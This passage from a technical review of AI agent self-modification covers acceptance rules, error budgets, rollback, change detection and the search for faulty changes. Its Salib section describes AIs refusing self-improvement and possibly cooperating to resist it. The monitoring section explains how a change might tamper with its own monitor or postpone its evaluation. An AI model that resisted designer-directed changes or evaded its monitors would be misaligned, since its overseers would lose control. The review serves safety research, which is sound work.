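The experimental evidence is limited. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same researchers trained a classifier on artificial data with and without a cap on the total size of its training steps. The experiment is related to the two-gate rule but does not test it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 per cent with the cap and 91.5 per cent without. The gap between test loss and training loss, a measure of overfitting, was 0.030 with the cap and 0.058 without. After both learners received the same small set of corrections, accuracy on other correction examples improved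 by 0.50 points for the capped learner and 0.44 for the uncapped one. The paper's error ranges are wider than either difference, so the experiment is more an illustration of the idea than evidence for it.

The two-gate rule would reject a modification that raises the agent's score by making it flexible enough to fit anything. It would accept B, which does better on the validation examples and need not enlarge the family. The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution and that the predictor stays the same between changes, but B behaves differently after 10,000 steps. The rule could also accept a change that makes the agent less able to learn, since a cap on capacity doesn't prevent capacity from shrinking. *Agentic Safety* therefore adds a learnability floor, which rejects changes that leave the agent too insensitive to correction. But the agent can measure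 this sensitivity only when it decides, so a change that causes a slow decline starting later would still pass.

### An error budget

An agent that tests many changes will eventually accept a bad one by luck. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a useless change, an agent that tries 20 useless changes has a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and set a single error budget for all the tests the agent will ever run.

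Before testing its k-th candidate, the machine sets aside part of a total budget δ. One possible schedule is

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 0.05, the first test can have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a change that brings no improvement, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. These limits never add up to more than 5 per cent, however many tests are run. The chance of ever accepting a useless change can't exceed their sum, whether or not the tests are independent. If the objective stays the same and the machine changes only by accepting candidates, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every accepted change is a real improvement.

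The machine must finalize each candidate before collecting new data on it, and every test counts against its budget, whether or not the candidate passes. Neither a restart nor the candidate may reset the budget or alter the test. Because the machine requires strict improvement, it also avoids what researchers on medical software call bio-creep, in which each new version may be slightly worse than the last. If every version were 1 per cent worse than the one before, performance would fall by about 40 per cent after 50 versions.

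As the budget shrinks, the machine needs more evidence for each change. Suppose a change improves the average score by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the machine should accept it at least 90 per cent of the time. About 2,360 paired comparisons are enough for the first candidate, 3,680 for the tenth and 5,030 for the hundredth, according to a formula in the paper.

Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a program that estimates integrals and can change how finely it divides them. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes per run. When the program adopted whatever looked better in a quick comparison on eight tasks, 76.5 per cent of the runs included at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, no run included such a change, and the share of integrals solved accurately rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing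 each change at the ordinary 5 per cent level also kept out every unhelpful change, and needed fewer comparisons than the error budget.

In simulations with random gains and losses, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3 and 4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that had no effect, not harmful ones. The stricter rule also rejected so many useful changes that the agent's final score was lower.

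The researchers also tested the rule on a neural network that classified images. The rule accepted a version that had been trained further at a lower learning rate and was 11.9 points more accurate on 25,000 paired comparisons. It rejected the next candidate, whose 0.4-point gain in development disappeared in the new comparisons. This was a single run with two decisions, so it shows that the procedure works in practice but provides little evidence about its long-run error rate.

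An error budget doesn't protect the agent from B. If the objective is average reward over 1,000 steps, B improves it, so accepting B doesn't count as an error. To catch B, the objective would have to cover the agent's whole life, and the machine might need thousands of test runs of a million steps each. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses or compare the agent's entire future with and without the change.

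The error budget also doesn't account for how much harm each error does. In the example at the start of this section, changing the penalty for failure from 0 to −5 per step turned a good decision into a bad one, but it would not change the error budget. A designer would have to choose a smaller δ for changes that could do more damage.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, if there is a limit to how strong the evidence from any one test can be, a machine with a fixed lifetime budget will almost certainly reach a point after which it rejects every change, including good ones.

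### Refusing to change

An agent could refuse the change from the start. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many capable AI systems would have good reason to refuse. People worry that a more capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and according to Salib, an AI that creates an improved version of itself faces the same danger.

Using the same reward for both versions doesn't solve the problem, because a system may learn a goal that differs from its reward. In one experiment that Salib describes, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys. In Salib's own example, an AI rewarded for making paper clips has learned to value bending metal. It trains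 a better version with the same reward, but this version finds that casting is more efficient and learns to value that instead. The new version makes more paper clips but fails by the old version's standards.

Salib argues that whether an AI would refuse to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and giving the improved version the right goals. Salib expects recognizing the risk to be the easiest and passing on the right goals the hardest. An AI that developed in this order would not make its first improvement until it knew how to pass on the right goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

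Agents that would rather not modify themselves may not get to choose. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, modifies itself because its designers programmed it to, and the program never checks whether the agent would rather stay as it is. Salib also argues that AI systems could cooperate to resist improvement, but they could do this only if they made such decisions themselves.

The argument applies most strongly to retraining, which could change the agent's goals and so cause a delayed harm. More paper clips would look like an improvement in an early test, and the loss by the old version's standards might show only later. The argument gives less reason to refuse B, which doesn't change the agent's goals. Salib considers faster hardware a relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement, though even great speed might lead to new goals. An agent that followed this reasoning might refuse a retraining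 that would have turned out well and accept a speed-up with a four-digit counter.

Refusing a change also gives up its possible benefits. In the numerical example, this loss averages 50,000 when failure means 0, and it grows if improvements build on one another. Suppose an agent earning 1 per step could adopt 20 modifications, each after a clean 1,000-step test. Each sound modification multiplies its reward by 1.1, but a single defect eventually reduces the reward to 0. If all 20 are sound, which the earlier calculation puts at a 34 per cent chance, the agent earns about 6.7 per step. Once all the delays have passed, agents that adopt the changes therefore average about 2.3 per step, compared with 1 for those that refuse them all, although about two thirds of the adopters earn nothing. A designer with thousands of independent agents might accept that risk, but one with a single agent, or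 whose agents all share the same code, might reasonably refuse.

Refusing every change doesn't make an agent safe either, because its original code may contain a delayed defect. The counter in the Boeing 787 was part of the original software, and the permanent fix was to replace that software. An agent that refused all changes would refuse such a repair. If it learns by updating its parameters, it would also have to stop learning. A workable policy therefore needs exceptions, and the agent would have to decide on each one while still in doubt.

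## Monitoring an adopted change, undoing it and finding the cause

An agent that adopts a modification without being sure it will help can keep measuring its reward and undo the modification if reward falls. This works only if the harm is reversible, and the agent loses more reward the longer it takes to notice the fall. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an early method of this kind, the success-story algorithm, which keeps re-evaluating every change throughout the agent's life.

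### The success-story algorithm

The agent keeps a stack, which is a list that it can add to or remove from only at the top. Before changing any part of its policy, it saves the old part on the stack. From time to time it also runs a check. If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, a check at time t goes as follows:

1. The agent finds the topmost checkpoint on the stack, which records an earlier time t′ and the total reward R(t′). It also finds the checkpoint below, from time t″. If there is none below, t″ is 0, the start of the agent's life. If the stack has no checkpoint at all, the agent adds one for time t and the check ends.
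2. It tests whether reward per step has been higher since t′ than since t″:

(R(t) − R(t′))/(t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″))/(t − t″)

3. If so, it adds a checkpoint for time t and goes back to work.
4. If not, it restores every part of the policy saved since t′, removes that checkpoint and returns to step 1.

After a check, the surviving checkpoints t₁, t₂ and so on satisfy

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

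The agent has therefore earned more reward per step since each surviving change than since any earlier checkpoint. These averages include reward earned after later changes, so an early change also gets credit for improvements it made possible. A change that passes one check must still pass every later one to be kept.

### Running it on the example

Suppose the agent works unmodified for 10,000 steps, adopts the reversible modification B, and runs a check after every step. With B, it earns 1.1 per step for 10,000 steps and then 0. When the harm begins, the agent has earned 21,000 in total, 11,000 of it since adopting B.

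| Steps since the harm began | Average since adopting B | Average since the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 1.050 | Keep |
| 500 | 1.048 | 1.024 | Keep |
| 900 | 1.009 | 1.005 | Keep |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Undo |

The agent undoes B 1,000 steps after the harm starts. In general, it keeps B until the average since adoption has fallen to the earlier average of 1. For a delay of D steps and a lag of x steps, this happens when

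1.1 × D/(D + x) = 1

so the lag x is a tenth of D. A longer good period gives the change more credit, and the agent takes longer to undo it. If B worked for a million steps, the agent would keep it for 100,000 steps after it failed.

The lag also depends on the size of the gain and the harm. If reward fell to 0.9 per step instead of 0, the agent would lose only 0.1 per step compared with its earlier average and would need 10,000 steps to use up the surplus of 1,000. If reward fell to −5 per step, the lag would be only about 167 steps.

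When the agent undoes B, it has earned 21,000 in 21,000 steps, the same as it would have earned unmodified. The algorithm therefore protects the agent from a net loss, at least if the old version would have kept earning 1 per step, but the agent keeps none of the gain.

### The main experiments

In one experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues had an agent search for programs that would take it through a 23 × 23 maze. The agent worked for ten rounds on each of four sets of goals, with each set adding a goal that was harder to reach. Whenever a program reached a goal, the agent made that program's instructions more likely in later searches. This usually helps, but it can bias the search towards solutions that suit only the old goals.

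The researchers ran the search with and without the success-story algorithm. In one condition, they reset the learned preferences whenever the goals changed, and in the other they kept them.

| Condition | Steps without the algorithm | Steps with it | Changes kept without it | Changes kept with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences reset | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 | 377 | 61 |
| Preferences kept | 1,820,000 | 873,000 | 996 | 63 |

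The algorithm undid most of the changes, and the search became faster. One case resembles a delayed harm: after the agent reached the fifth goal, its preferences fitted the shortest solution to that goal so closely that it had trouble finding a solution to the sixth. When too little new reward followed, the algorithm undid some of the changes to its preferences, which made the sixth goal easier to solve. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each method separately. When preferences carried over between goal sets, the search without the algorithm worked only at low learning rates, while the search with it solved every task at every rate they tried.

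In another experiment, the policy included the instructions for changing it, so the agent could change how it changed itself. It learned to compute a series of functions ending with (x + y − z)⁸. This took about 100 million trials, whereas Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. The agent made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 were still in effect at the end.

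These changes affected only probabilities stored in the policy, which the agent could restore exactly. The experiments therefore don't show how well the algorithm handles changes that are hard to undo.

### When to run a check

Real rewards vary by chance, so checking too often can make an agent discard good changes. Suppose the reward at each step has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent knows that the unmodified version averages exactly 1. If it compared averages after every step, it would have about an 87 per cent chance of eventually undoing the sound modification A, because a few unlucky steps soon after adoption are enough. Waiting 1,000 steps before the first comparison would reduce this chance to about 0.2 per cent.

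Schmidhuber and colleagues say there is no good way to choose the times of checks in advance, because the agent doesn't know how long rewards will take to arrive. They therefore let the policy influence the timing, so that the agent can learn when to check. According to *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011), the agent learns to extend its evaluations until its reward statistics are reliable.

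In the function experiment, a check took place only after the agent had received five non-zero rewards following a series of self-modifications. With this trigger, the algorithm would never undo B, because every reward is 0 once B fails and so the next check never comes. A timer that forces a check every few thousand steps would solve this problem.

### Detecting a drop without waiting for the average

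A change-detection test looks for a recent drop in reward, whatever came before it. The best-known one is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it as a running score W that starts at 0. After each reward x, the agent updates it to

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

where f₀(x) is the probability density of that reward if all is well and f₁(x) is its density after the harm begins. The agent raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Because W never falls below 0, a long good period doesn't build up credit that the harm must first use up.

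With a standard deviation of 1 and a fall from 1.1 to 0, each reward adds 1.1 × (0.55 − x) to the score. The score therefore tends to fall before the harm and to rise afterwards. If α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms per step, the agent can set b to |ln α|. For small α, the average lag is then about

|ln α| / K

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. Here K is 1.1²/2, or 0.605.

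| Average time between false alarms | Threshold b | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 steps | 6.9 | 11 steps |
| At least 1,000,000 steps | 13.8 | 23 steps |
| At least 1,000,000,000 steps | 20.7 | 34 steps |

These lags are the same whether B worked for 10,000 steps or a million. With a lag of 23 steps, the agent would keep about 977 of the 1,000 it gained from B. No other test can have a much shorter lag at such low false-alarm rates. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) credits Gary Lorden with proving this for the worst-case lag as false alarms become rare, and George Moustakides with proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

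A false alarm makes the agent give up a sound modification, at least for a while. If it runs the old version for 1,000 steps after each alarm before trying the change again, then with a false alarm every 1,000 steps it would spend half its time unmodified and lose half the benefit. With one false alarm per million steps, it would lose only about 100 in reward over those million steps. Xie and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a much smaller shift, of a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. In their simulated series, a threshold of 2 led to an alarm 60 steps after the shift, while a threshold of 1 caused a false alarm at step 112.

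The agent must also decide how large a drop to test for. A test designed for a fall to 0 lowers the score whenever reward is above 0.55, so it would almost never detect a fall to 0.9. A test designed for a fall from 1.1 to 0.9 adds 0.2 × (1 − x) to the score at each step. With a threshold of 13.8, it would detect a fall to 0.9 after about 690 steps and a fall to 0 after about 70. It would tend not to detect a fall to 1.05, which is sensible because the modified agent would still be earning more than the old one.

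An agent that doesn't know its normal reward has to estimate it. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2017) does this from the first M observations, then runs CUSUM against the estimate. If reward is already declining during those observations, the estimate will be too low and the alarm will come late. The choice of test can also affect the delay. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites results in which the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a related test, detects late changes with a shorter average lag than CUSUM.

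Many alarms are hard to interpret. *AgentEval* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating each step of an agent's work, reports 23 alarms during a pilot, of which eight were genuine, twelve were borderline and three were false. *Sports Agent* (2026) warns that a single failure may come from chance or faulty data, so changing the agent in response risks fitting the change to noise.

Rollback can shorten a loss but can't prevent the initial drop, because even a correct alarm comes after the harm has begun. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) introduced faulty updates into a robot's skills twelve times under each of three conditions. Performance initially fell by 14.5 per cent with no protection and by 17.6 per cent with rollback alone, but didn't fall on average when updates were tested before adoption.

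### Why long delays hide the cause

The agent can't tell from an alarm alone which of its past changes caused the harm. Working out which earlier actions led to a later reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it becomes harder as the delay grows.

Algorithms such as Q-learning pass information about a reward backwards one step at a time. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) analyse the case where all estimates start at 0 and the only reward comes at the end of an episode. An action i steps before the last one gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and that update is the reward multiplied by αⁱ⁺¹, where α is now the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the first update for an action ten steps before the last one is a hundred-billionth of the reward. They conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay, though more slowly if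 the agent always passes through the same states.

Eligibility traces speed this up by keeping a fading record of recent actions, so that a reward can update all of them at once. If the record is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, an action 100 steps back receives about 0.003 per cent of the update, and one 10,000 steps back receives a fraction of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. Monte Carlo methods avoid this decay by crediting each action with the total reward that follows it, but that total also includes the effects of everything else that happened.

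RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network to predict, at every step, an episode's total reward. When an action changes the prediction, RUDDER assigns the difference to that action as its reward, so the reward is no longer delayed until the outcome. In one test, an agent could either defuse a time bomb for a reward at the end of the episode or run away for small immediate rewards. Agents trained with RUDDER learned to defuse the bomb significantly faster than those trained with the other methods at every delay tested. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER finished with a higher average score than the standard algorithm in 29 and a lower one in 23, with its clearest gains in games with long delays.

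RUDDER learns from many completed episodes, but an agent that has adopted B once has seen only one collapse. It can't tell from its own history whether B or one of its other changes caused the collapse. To find out, it would need records from other agents that had made different combinations of changes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also say that RUDDER's network has trouble with very long sequences, and in the Atari experiments they limited its training to stretches of 500 frames.

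Later methods have not removed the difficulty. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors to RUDDER, including one that spreads the final reward evenly over all actions. *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces* (2025) addresses delays of up to several minutes in models of biological learning, where ordinary traces work poorly if many events intervene. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) cites a survey of 47 credit assignment methods for language-model agents, which found that a signal given only at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), backpropagation through time, which traces an error back through every intervening step, requires more resources as the interval grows. The less demanding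 local rules it reviews have not been shown to work over longer delays.

The success-story algorithm has no such decay, because its stack keeps old changes until they are undone. But it always undoes the newest changes first, so the agent can lose a good change that came after a bad one. Suppose that 5,000 steps after adopting B, the agent adopts a sound modification C, which raises its reward from 1.1 to 1.2 per step. When B fails 5,000 steps later, the algorithm undoes C after about 455 steps and B only after 1,500.

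### Searching the saved versions

Self-modifications are easier to trace than ordinary actions if the agent saves a version of itself after each one, because it can then run the old versions again. Suppose it has made 1,024 changes, and the original version works but the latest one fails. The agent can use bisection, as programmers often do in this situation, and start by running version 512. If that version fails, the harmful change is among the first 512, and otherwise it is among the last 512. Each trial halves the number of candidates, so the agent finds the change in ten trials.

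With a delay of 10,000 steps, though, each trial has to last at least that long to show a failure. The agent can save time by running several copies at once. For example, it could run versions 32, 64 and so on up to 992, which narrows the search to 32 changes, and then run the 31 versions needed to tell these apart.

| Method | Trials | Time needed | Total steps run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version after another | Up to 1,023 | 10,230,000 steps | 10,230,000 |
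| Bisection | 10 | 100,000 steps | 100,000 |
| 31 copies at a time | 62 | 20,000 steps | 620,000 |
| Bisection with saved state | 10 | 200 steps | 200 |

The last row assumes that the agent also saved the state that had built up before the failure. If the counter stood at 9,990, the agent can load that value into each version and run the version for only about 20 steps. This doesn't always work, because an old version may be unable to read the saved state, or the state may be what causes the failure. For example, if the agent's skill library is full of obsolete skills, even the original version may fail with it. The agent should therefore try the saved state on the original version first. If the original version fails, searching the code changes may lead the agent to blame the wrong change.

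A trial can also give the wrong answer by chance. If each trial is right 95 per cent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 per cent of the time, and a single mistake sends the search to the wrong half. The agent can repeat each trial, but that takes more time.

An agent might save trials by guessing which change caused the harm. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) gives some idea of how well this might work. Before each round of self-modification, a language model listed the tasks it expected its edits to fix and those they might break. It fixed 33.7 per cent of the tasks it expected to fix. Only 11.8 per cent of the tasks it flagged as at risk got worse, and it failed to flag almost nine tenths of the tasks that did get worse. Finding the cause of a known failure may be easier than predicting one, but an agent that overlooked a risk when it made an edit may overlook it again.

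Once the agent has found the harmful version, it may not need to undo every change in it. *AutoSaddler* (2026) instructs its agent to compare the code before and after a harmful change and remove only the lines that caused the problem.

### When changes interact

Bisection works only if every version after the harmful change also fails. Suppose change 200 adds the four-digit counter, change 400 restarts the program every 5,000 steps, and change 900 removes the restarts because they seem unnecessary. Versions 200 to 399 fail, versions 400 to 899 work, and versions from 900 on fail again. Bisection first tests version 512, which works, so it never tests earlier versions. After ten trials, it identifies change 900 as the cause. Undoing that change stops the harm but leaves the counter in place, so a later change that affects the restarts could bring the failure back.

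Two changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Bisection then finds the later one, although it may be better to repair the earlier one. Testing every pair is impractical, since 1,024 changes make 523,776 pairs. *EvolveNet* (2026), which combines changes made by several agents, notes that the behaviour of each agent's version doesn't reveal which edit caused it, and that edits may conflict once they are in the same program.

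Side effects of this kind appear common. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let agents write new rules for themselves and tested each rule by replaying earlier tasks. Of the 383 rules that failed this test, 211 fixed the problem they were written for but made something else worse. Because accepted rules can still interact, the system also replays all its recorded tasks with all the rules in force. This can detect a harmful combination only if a recorded task triggers it.

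In *DynaHarness* (2026), a change to a robot agent raised its success rate on the targeted tasks from 55.8 to 61.7 per cent. But in a full evaluation of 800 episodes, the changed agent succeeded 70.75 per cent of the time and the existing version 72.75 per cent, so the researchers kept the existing version. The paper doesn't call this a confirmed loss, and a two-point difference over 800 episodes could easily be chance.

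### Why a rollback may not restore the old agent

To undo a change, the agent needs information that the change may have destroyed. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. The new setting contains only the 60, so the agent can't restore the old limit unless it saved the 30 first. A fixed instruction to set the limit back to 30 would also be wrong if the agent made the same change where the limit started at a different value.

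Sah and colleagues had a language model write modifications and matching undo programs for 600 tasks, and tested each pair from many starting states. In 478 cases the modification improved the agent's abilities, but in 197 of these the undo program didn't reliably restore the earlier state. The model had only basic commands for saving and restoring settings, prompts and tools. Even a program with access to the correct earlier states could repair only 48 of the 197 failures with these commands. With further commands for files, network connections and the order of components, it could repair 191.

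Most of these changes were therefore reversible in principle, but the agent lacked the means to save or restore what mattered. But the test covered only the agent's own software, and a rollback can't recall an email or make a customer forget a bad experience. The success-story algorithm has the same limit because it restores the policy but not the environment.

### How monitoring fails

The table lists four ways in which monitoring or rollback can fail, and how an agent or its designer could tell them apart.

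| Cause of the failure | What the agent observes | A check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is irreversible | Reward stays low after rollback | The saved version works in an undamaged copy of the environment |
| The change altered the monitor | Reward appears normal | An outside count of reward differs from the agent's log |
| The environment changed at the same time | Reward falls, or a harm stays hidden | An unmodified copy running alongside shows what the old version would earn |
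| The saved version no longer fits its surroundings | The restored version does worse than it used to | It works in a copy of the old surroundings but not in the present ones |

If the harm is irreversible, the success-story algorithm can make things worse. Reward stays at 0 after the algorithm undoes B, so the averages keep falling. It then undoes earlier changes one by one, including good ones, until none are left. An agent can avoid this by stopping the rollbacks if the first one doesn't help.

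A change to the monitor itself is harder to notice, because no alarm goes off. The success-story algorithm has a related weakness, since it lets the policy postpone its own evaluation. Tayebati and colleagues keep the evaluator, the acceptance test and the recorded tasks out of the agent's reach. They assume the agent doesn't try to get around these protections, and acknowledge that the system can't detect a harm that none of its measures cover. For a warehouse robot, the simplest protection may be to have someone other than the robot count the parcels.

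A change in the environment can make a sound modification look harmful. Suppose that after 10,000 steps with modification A, all rewards halve. A now earns 0.55 per step, and the old version would earn 0.5. The success-story algorithm compares A with the old version's past reward of 1, so it undoes A about 2,200 steps after the drop. A change in the environment can also hide a defect. If all rewards double just as a defect halves the modified agent's output, the agent keeps earning 1.1 per step. Neither the success-story algorithm nor CUSUM would detect anything, although the old version would now earn 2.

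*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) deals with this by running an agent that never changes itself on the same tasks and subtracting any change in that agent's performance. In the example, giving an unmodified copy 1 per cent of the tasks would reduce reward by about 0.001 per step while the modification works. The copy would complete about ten tasks in every 1,000 steps, so the comparison would reveal a large difference fairly soon but a small one only slowly.

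The saved version can also become outdated while the new one is running. A supplier may change its data format, or other programs may come to depend on the new version. Running the saved version briefly from time to time lets the agent detect such problems before it needs to switch back. Using it for 100 steps in every 10,000 would reduce reward by 10, or 1 per cent of what the modification gains over that period.
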